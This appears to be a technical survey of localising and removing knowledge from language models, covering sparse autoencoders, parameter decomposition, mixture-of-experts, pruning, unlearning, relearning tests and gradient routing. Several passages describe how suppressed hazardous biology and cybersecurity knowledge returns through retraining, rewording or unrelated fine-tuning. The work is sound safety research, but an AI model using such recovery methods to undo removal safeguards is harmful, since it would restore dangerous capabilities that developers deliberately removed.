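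Ablating feature j means subtracting z_j·d_j from x. This leaves the other features and the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which is the part of x that the dictionary failed to capture. If some of the unwanted knowledge is in the error, the ablation doesn't remove it. The error can matter a great deal. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite an SAE with 16 million features that stood in for one layer of GPT-4. With the error discarded, the model predicted text only about as well as it had after a tenth of its training.

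A good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features either. Korznikov's group made artificial activations by combining about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200 known ones, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each captured 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to remove something rare, such as the steps for making a particular toxin.

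The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues tested transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. One chemistry feature in a small dictionary might therefore become dozens in a larger one, and an engineer who ablated only the most obvious would leave the rest.

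### Splitting up the weights

SAEs divide activations, but a model's knowledge is in its weights, which parameter decomposition divides directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical. Both look for components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible in use on any one input. In toy networks, these methods recovered mechanisms that researchers already knew were there, including mechanisms in superposition and mechanisms that spanned multiple neurons.

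Bushnaq's group, led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended this to a complete language model. Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one components, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

A second network estimates how important each component is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies every component by a number m, which can lie anywhere between g and 1, and checks whether the model's output changes. A component with g = 1 has to stay fully on. One with g = 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same regardless. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

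L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_few + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

- L_adversarial is the change in output when an optimiser picks the values of m that do the most damage.
- L_random is the same change for randomly chosen values of m.
- L_few grows with the importance scores, so it favours using few components per token.
- L_frequency adds a penalty for components that matter on many tokens, which encourages the method to break them into simpler ones.
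- L_remainder is the part of the weights that the components leave out.

The model had four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 components had a measurable effect, and processing a typical token required 205 of them. Unlike the transcoders, the method used nearly the same number of components when up to eight times as many were available.

The components often spanned several attention heads. Several heads in one layer attended to the previous token, and a researcher searching head by head would probably have labelled the strongest of them the "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues found one component in the query weights and one in the key weights that together produced this behaviour across the heads. Removing the interaction between these two components destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been at least moderately strong.

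Some components were also good targets for removal. On a prompt where the model should close an angle bracket, it gave the right token a probability of 0.547. Deleting one component lowered this to 0.158, deleting another lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still detected that something needed closing.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important components on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had passed about 12% of the way through training. The method also depends on components being inactive most of the time. In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter objected that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method can find such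 components, as it did for the previous token, but that separating several circuits in one layer would be hard if they were all active on every token.

The largest model to which parameter decomposition has been applied is Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and only one of its matrices was decomposed. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each component to a feature in the activations and train the components to reproduce their matrix's output rather than the whole model's. To test whether components had a coherent meaning, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component. It chose correctly 57% of the time for their components and 22% for those from Bushnaq's method, compared with 20% for guessing.

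Deleting components chosen to affect one feature in Qwen-3-8B was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random ones, but the change in the target feature was still only about 5% of the change in other features. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and found parts of the name-choosing circuit. Removing one pair of components inside a head, rather than the whole head, largely stopped the head from attending to the repeated name.

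### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models already come in pieces. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σ g_i(x)·E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. If one expert held the biology and another the law, removing a subject would be as easy as deleting a file. Developers can assign subjects to modules before training, but in ordinary training the router and the experts develop together, with no instruction about who gets what.

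Few of the resulting experts specialise in one subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert were devoted to one subject, all 20 of its features would be in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the average was 11.3, so an expert handles a very mixed collection of somewhat related topics.

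Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, unrelated topics seldom appear together, so they can share an expert without interfering, much as features share neurons in superposition. Second, developers usually penalise the router for using some experts much more than others. When a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, that penalty pushes tokens from the same subject towards different experts.

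Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They found that single neurons in experts matched single concepts better than neurons in ordinary models did. However, they compared the best result from any layer and, for mixture-of-experts models, any expert, which gave those models many more chances to do well. Language may divide experts more than subject does. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model preferred either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

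Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, reach the opposite conclusion. In each of ten models, they identified the expert most associated with mathematics and tripled the weight the router gave it. Scores on a sample of maths questions rose by 3–45%. This shows that the expert can help with maths, but not that the model's maths ability depends on it or that it does little else, both of which an engineer would need to know before deleting it.

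The disagreement is easier to understand at the level of neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and kept the top 6.25% for each subject. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples on different subjects shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random sets.

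The neurons for a subject were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other subjects. Among the neurons selected for only one subject, 66–83% were in experts where that subject was over-represented, and the router tended to favour those experts for that subject. Deleting whole experts would therefore remove much of a subject along with parts of several others. Removing selected neurons across many experts should affect other subjects less, though most of the top neurons for a subject were also among the top neurons for at least one other.

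Multiple-choice questions and free writing on the same content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, so a search based on a multiple-choice test could miss many of the neurons a model uses when it writes about that content.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

All these methods look for separate parts in networks whose training did not particularly encourage such parts to form. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to encourage them in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained networks with nearly all the weights forced to be zero, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes more connections than such a network has available.

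The models resembled GPT-2 and learned from Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

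They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their units were very fine: a single neuron, a single channel (one number) inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

1. Give each unit i a number τ_i. If τ_i is positive the unit stays on, and otherwise its activation is fixed at its average over the training text.
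2. Adjust all the τ's by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the task and the number of units left on. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
3. Find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86.

Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. They were also necessary for their tasks, since ablating only a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task.

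One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head ten layers into the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

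The researchers also used another circuit, which counts nested brackets, to predict mistakes. It measures nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model did fail on long lists.

The circuits are still not completely separate. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its units also respond to other things in ordinary code, so deleting the circuit would probably affect more than quotation marks. The overlap was greater for more complex tasks.

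This separation takes much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

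Sparse training creates separation, as the group-sparsity penalty did in the parity experiments, so small circuits in a sparse model are not evidence that a dense model has them. To connect the two, Gao's group trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When the group changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test worked less well, and both tests involved steering a model rather than removing anything from it.

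### Whether the right unit can make any knowledge look localised

Any piece of knowledge can be localised given enough freedom to choose the unit. If a copy of a model is retrained from scratch without some piece of knowledge, subtracting the difference between the two sets of weights from the original removes that knowledge perfectly. If that difference counts as a unit, every piece of knowledge is localised in a single unit, and the term "localised" becomes meaningless.

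Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which every input gets its own component. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight of 3. Someone could split this weight into a component of 3 for the input 1, another component of 3 for the input 2, and a remainder of −3 that is never needed. The pieces add up to 3, and each input needs only its own component to produce the right answer. But this split is a lookup table and explains nothing about how the model works.

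They guard against this by requiring that the output stay the same when unimportant components are switched on or off in any combination. If the component for the input 2 is on while the model processes the input 1, the weight becomes 6 and the answer is wrong, so the fake split fails. Real decompositions don't fully pass this test either. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when an optimiser had 20 steps to find the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components, and 40.2 when it had 320 steps. Bushnaq's group argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an optimiser can exploit faint noise in circuits that are barely involved, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Cao and colleagues left the requirement out because it gave mixed or worse results, so their more readable components are less protected against this objection.

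SAEs also do poorly when compared with random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding the directions, or the patterns that activate them, at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of precise edits to what the model recalls, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. SAEs trained on these random transformers often got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real ones. An interpretable feature, or even a successful edit, is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that unit.

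To show that a skill is localised, researchers could fix the set of candidate units before choosing the skill, then run the same search, with the same limit on the number of units, for an arbitrary target such as a random mixture of questions from unrelated subjects. They would then delete the units each search found and test both deletions on new inputs. If the arbitrary mixture could be removed as cleanly as the real skill, the result would reflect the search method rather than how the network stores the skill. Zhou's group ran a partial version of this check. They calculated how much the neurons for two samples on the same subject would overlap if the samples used the same experts but random neurons within them, and the real overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher. The subject neurons are therefore unlikely to reflect only the router's choice of experts, but the check doesn't show how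 cleanly they could be removed.

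## Cutting a trained model and testing whether the knowledge is gone

After choosing a kind of unit, an engineer has to choose which ones to cut. The direct way is to delete the units that matter more for the forget set (examples of what to remove) than for the retain set (examples of what to keep). Most unlearning methods instead retrain the model without deleting any units. With either approach, the model may stop giving an answer even though it still stores the knowledge.

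### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron n a score:

Score(n) = I(forget set, n) / (I(retain set, n) + ε)

Here I is the average size of the neuron's activation on a set of texts, ignoring its sign, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3. The researchers deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores. They then recalculated the scores in the damaged model, which helps to catch backup neurons, and repeated the process up to 50 times.

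Their main test tried to remove programming ability from models with up to about 7 billion weights. In the largest OPT model, from Meta, cutting enough to lower accuracy at predicting code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on other text by 5%. When code accuracy fell by 80%, accuracy on other text fell by 20%. Both declined gradually, whereas code accuracy should have collapsed first if programming had its own neurons.

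Closely related skills were harder to separate. Python, for example, was harder to separate from other programming languages than programming was from general text. The architecture and training also mattered. In OPT-1.3B, pruning MLP neurons opened a gap of up to 59.6 percentage points between the performance losses on code and on other text, compared with 28.4 for pruning neurons inside attention heads. In Pythia-1.4B the figures were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference comes from dropout, which was used to train OPT but not Pythia. They had expected dropout to make skills less separable by encouraging spare copies of them.

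Some skills share so many neurons that removing one skill without affecting the others is hardly possible. *SIMU* (2025) looked for neurons critical to a forget set in the small model OLMo-1B, using a benchmark whose forget and retain sets are very similar. It found 1,768 neurons that mattered only to the forget set and more than 13,000 that mattered to both sets. Updating the shared neurons as well gave slightly better results than leaving them unchanged, but the difference was not significant.

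Pochinkov and Schoots guessed that pruning would be more likely than other methods to remove a skill rather than hide it. They didn't test this by retraining the pruned models, because of the cost.

### Pruning compared with distillation

An engineer who wants a model that does only one thing could also train a new one. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning and with ordinary training from scratch.

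The first experiments used networks that only had to recognise handwritten even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. For a given final size, pruning a larger network and then retraining it needed less data than the alternatives. It was also the only approach that reliably reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python documents. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B to various sizes and trained what was left on Python. They compared these pruned models with new models, also of various sizes, that were either trained from scratch or distilled from Llama-3.1-8B. At the same size and with the same amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python substantially better, though the researchers call this finding tentative because they did not tune every model fully.

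After moderate retraining, models pruned at random did about as well as models that had lost the units with the lowest scores for Python. Pruning's advantage over distillation therefore seems to come from starting with trained weights, wherever in the network they are. This is a concern for anyone pruning for safety, because those weights may also contain the knowledge that pruning was supposed to remove. Michaud's group did not test what their pruned language models could still do outside Python.

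### Unlearning by gradient updates

Gradient-based unlearning continues training with a loss that combines two aims:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The constant α sets the weight given to preserving everything else. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three common versions, which differ mainly in the first term.

- **Gradient difference** uses L_forget = log π, where π is the probability the model gives to the unwanted answer. Minimising this makes the answer less likely. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss keeps rewarding a fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, and training can wreck the model.
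- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** uses L_forget = (2/β)·log(1 + (π/π₀)^β), where π₀ is the probability the original model gave. With β = 1, this starts at 1.39 and approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so the pressure fades.
- **Representation misdirection (RMU)** uses L_forget = ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the activation vector at one layer, u is a random direction and c sets its length. On forget-set text, this pushes the activations towards a meaningless pattern. The retain term keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

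All three losses measure what the model computes on the forget set, so training can satisfy them by overriding the stored information.

### Removal and suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and an engineer makes it unlearn this. Now imagine that the true year had been 1949, and that everything else had happened in the same way. If unlearning really removes the answer, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

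I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Suppression leaves the answer in the weights and stops the model from giving it. A system described by Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, is an unusually clear case. It keeps the original model and uses it to draft every reply. It then checks how much more likely the draft is under the original model than under an unlearned copy:

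G = average over tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If G is above a threshold, the system rejects the draft and generates another with the offending words blocked. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, its forgetting scores approached those of a model never trained on the data to be forgotten. But the original weights are unchanged, so they still contain that knowledge.

Suppression like this may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own computers. It offers no protection once someone else has the weights, because they can run the original model without the filter. Undoing suppression that is inside a single set of weights takes a little more work, and relearning tests measure how much.

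### What a relearning test measures

A relearning test trains the cut model further and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. Some of it will return even after perfect removal, since any working model can learn new material. The natural comparison is therefore a model of the same design that never saw the forget set. The cut model passes if it learns the material no faster than this comparison model and still performs well on the retain set.

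The number of training steps is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model recovers a fact after 50 steps, the fact may still have been in its weights, or it may just be easy to learn. The result also depends on the settings of the extra training, so a fair test uses several settings and counts the fastest recovery.

For a large model, training the comparison model can cost as much as training the original. Deeb and Roger devised a test that avoids this. They make a model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event should not reveal the year of another. If the untrained facts come back too, they must have been in the weights all along. The measure is

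recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the untrained facts / accuracy of the original model on the same facts

with both models tested after the same retraining. The rate doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone, because the test is multiple choice. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so if the original model scores 80%, a model that knows nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 31%.

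A model can also appear to resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it more broadly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and some of those that recovered little had already lost their general abilities. A test that used only the forget set would have ranked them among the best.

### How fast knowledge comes back

Unlearning methods performed poorly in tests from 2024. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly in Llama 3 8B. They limited each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. For facts learned in the model's original training, retraining on 628 facts restored accuracy on 157 others to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that even training on unrelated data could restore almost all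 of the lost performance. Rewording a question, or showing the model five worked examples first, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold without any training.

Newer work has reduced the recovery of knowledge through retraining but hasn't prevented it. In the TRIAGE tests, retraining raised accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a later variant of it. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, but its performance also worsened after one pass of training on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower recovery with its method than with NPO and other standard methods, but still faster recovery than in a model retrained without the data.

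*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models also tend to recover forgotten content when someone fine-tunes them on data that does not contain it. This can happen even when the new data consists of questions about different invented authors, if those questions have the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones, according to an overview in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026). A developer who adapts an unlearned model for customer service could therefore bring the knowledge back by accident.

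There has been some progress in preventing recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had forgotten equally well, and less of the forgotten knowledge returned with its method under Deeb and Roger's test. Choi and colleagues also reduced recovery by changing how the optimiser adjusts each weight matrix, while keeping the same loss functions.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

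Better forgetting losses may help only up to a point, because they can only make a model behave as if it had never learned something. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model imitates that behaviour almost perfectly. They trained one small language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

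On these texts, the two models now behaved almost identically. But when both were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same for arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. A model's outputs therefore can't show whether knowledge is gone, even when compared with those of the ideal model.

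A possible remedy is to suppress the knowledge and then distil the suppressed model, the teacher, into a fresh one, the student. The student learns from the teacher's outputs and doesn't inherit the weights that hold the hidden knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. The students relearned the suppressed knowledge far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. Students were less resistant to relearning when their teachers performed worse, as with RMU in arithmetic, which left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills to keep, compared with 80% for the best method.

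Training a new model is expensive, so the group also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation retraining needed. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering would need labels for all of it.

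The results were weaker in a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the return of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered scores on the general knowledge test MMLU by 4.88% on average. Other methods had similar trade-offs. The researchers think they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

The method doesn't require knowing where the knowledge is, because it damages every weight and relies on the teacher to restore what should stay. Its success raises the question of whether cutting only the parts that hold the knowledge could work as well with much less compute.

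### LACUNA: unlearning facts from known weights

*LACUNA*, from July 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether cutting a trained model removes the knowledge. Its researchers trained personal details of invented people into chosen weights of two models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, so they knew where an ideal cut should go. The 1,200 profiles included details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers.

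1. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The eligible weights were all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.
2. They continued the models' training on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text could change any weight. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group.
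3. They taught the models to answer questions about the profiles by training small additions to the last two blocks, and kept only profiles whose details the models could recall.
4. They made three groups the source of the forget set and three the source of the retain set. For each type of detail, each set had 100 people.

They then ran three existing unlearning methods. AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the forget and retain sets require different changes, and edits only those. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. For comparison, the researchers built OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the weights that hold the forget set.

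To measure precision, the researchers gave each weight a score for how much unlearning had changed it, or for how much unlearning had reversed the change made when the model learned the profiles. Precision is the chance that a random weight from the correct set scores higher than a random weight from outside it. Suppose two correct weights score 5 and 2, and three others score 3, 1 and 1. The correct weight scores higher in five of the six pairs, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that ignores location gets 0.5. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported each method's best result.

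These are the results for email addresses. The forget and retain columns give the share of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 points | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 points | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 points | 0.515 |
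| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 points | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 points | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 points | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 points | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 points | 0.911 |

OracleGrad's precision is high because it could change only the weights that held the information. The other methods' precision was strikingly close to chance. In the 7B model, MemFlex suppressed the addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad did, but its changes were not detectably concentrated in the weights that held them. SimNPO was the most precise of the ordinary methods, but it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, and this damage doesn't show up on the retain set.

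The researchers then tested whether the details could be recovered. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people it had memorised, then prompted it 200 times for each person in the forget set. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed email addresses for many people, those with SimNPO for fewer, and those with OracleGrad for the fewest. This is some of the best evidence that cutting the right part of a network makes forgetting last.

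The advantage did not hold for every kind of detail. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all in the 7B model, an exception the researchers could not explain. The 7B model generally leaked much less than the 1B model, perhaps only because the attack was too weak for it. SimNPO and OracleGrad tended to leak the same people's details, and the researchers suggest that some profiles are harder to unlearn. The model may instead have guessed some of the email addresses from people's names.

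OracleGrad also uses a different loss from SimNPO and a different procedure from AlphaEdit, so location isn't the only difference between them. A stricter test would run gradient difference twice, once on the correct weights and once on an equal number of wrong ones. Lee, Hwang and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found no advantage to the correct location. They didn't try to recover the facts, though, so location may matter mainly for keeping an answer from returning.

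Qian and colleagues, who found that the storage site often wasn't the best place to intervene, also ran experiments on the LACUNA models. When they used gradient difference, the ranking of methods for choosing weights depended on the type of detail. When they repeated a comparison with new random seeds, the two leading methods swapped places. They did not test whether the details could resurface, so their results don't contradict OracleGrad's advantage on that measure. But the results make it risky to generalise from one type of detail.

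### Whether knowledge at random weights resembles natural storage

Ordinary training does not confine a person's details to a random 5% of the weights, so LACUNA is informative about real models only if knowledge confined this way behaves like knowledge stored without that constraint.

There are some reasons to think it might. The models kept most of their general abilities, and they memorised about as much when the researchers assigned each group whole neurons and attention heads instead of scattered weights. Transformers can evidently store such facts in any of many places, and the weights that ordinary training uses may be nearly as arbitrary as a random mask.

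But the masks also remove one of the main difficulties. No weight belongs to two groups, so text about the people to forget and text about the people to keep never changed the same weights. In a real model, the two kinds of knowledge may overlap heavily, as they did in SIMU. The researchers also made the task easier by using different types of detail for the two sets, for example forgetting email addresses while keeping another type. They did this because some methods failed when both sets had the same type. OracleGrad shows what a precise cut can achieve when the two kinds of knowledge barely overlap.

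The timing is also artificial, because the models learned the profiles after their original training. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust for facts added this way than for facts learned in the original training. If so, knowledge from the original training may be easier to recover after unlearning with any of the methods in LACUNA, including OracleGrad.

The sets of weights assigned to each group are also large. With 1% or 2% of the eligible weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful, and with 5% they still memorised less than models trained without masks. In the 1B model, 5% is tens of millions of weights for about 200 people, which is a small share of the network but far more than the handful of neurons per fact that earlier researchers had hoped to find.

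LACUNA expresses doubt that ordinary models store memories very locally, or that anyone will always be able to find them. For sensitive data, it suggests confining memorisation to chosen weights or modules during training, so that nobody has to search for the memories afterwards.

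## Training a model so that chosen knowledge lands in a removable part

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. Researchers call this data filtering and judge other removal methods against it, because a model never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. But someone has to identify all the relevant text in a vast number of documents, and the model learns normally from whatever they miss. Each training run also produces only one set of abilities, so a company that wanted to offer advanced virology to vetted laboratories but not to the public would have to train two models.

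A developer could instead train one model on all the text, control which units learn from which text, and later delete the units that hold the unwanted knowledge. LACUNA controlled training in this way for its tests.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. Ordinary training calculates slopes backwards through the network, from the loss to the earliest layer. Gradient routing multiplies the slopes by numbers that depend on the example:

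∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ_u α_vu · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v)

Here v is the output of one unit, the sum covers every unit u that takes v as an input, and the tilde marks an adjusted slope. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting an α to 0 stops any learning signal from passing back along that connection. For example, suppose a text about viruses gives two neurons slopes of 0.4 and −0.2. With an α of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, only the weights behind the first neuron change. Both neurons still help to predict the text, because the method alters only how the model learns.

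The group tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set consisted of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total.

1. They added extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. They trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they reduced or even reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons did most of it.
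3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story was labelled, filtering best withstood retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU after the researchers adjusted for the general damage gradient routing had caused. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, but it also left the model worse at predicting the other stories.

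In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially harmed the model on both kinds of text, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text. The researchers then repaired the model with ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents. The loss stayed 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so the virology knowledge was harder to restore, but the remaining gap was small.

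### Absorption

An unlabelled forest story updates the whole network in the usual way, but this mostly doesn't undo the separation. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples first build useful features in the chosen units. Those units are also active when the model reads unlabelled text about the same subject, so they improve its predictions there. The rest of the network then has less error to correct and learns less about the subject.

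With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the chosen units raise p from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient passed back from that score to every other unit shrinks in size from 0.9 to 0.1.

One piece of evidence is a model in which the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension also lined up with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. In the virology model, the loss stayed about as high when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement. The effect also appeared in a small agent trained by trial and error.

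The failure of an older design, DEMix, supports the explanation. DEMix gives each subject its own module and switches on only one module per layer at a time. The forest module therefore can't help with unlabelled forest stories, and the other module has to learn them from scratch. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest module improved DEMix's predictions of forest stories.

### Selective gradient masking

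*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) presented a refined version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the forget set, and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Units active while predicting | Units updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Reserved units only |
| Labelled as retain | All except the reserved units | All except the reserved units |
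| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for retain text trains the model to work without the reserved units, so deleting them should do less damage than it did in the virology model. SGTM also blocks learning more precisely than the original method. The original method stopped slopes at the neurons' outputs, which changed the slopes reaching earlier layers, and it let forget text alter some weights it was supposed to protect. SGTM calculates every slope normally, then sets the slopes of the protected weights to zero.

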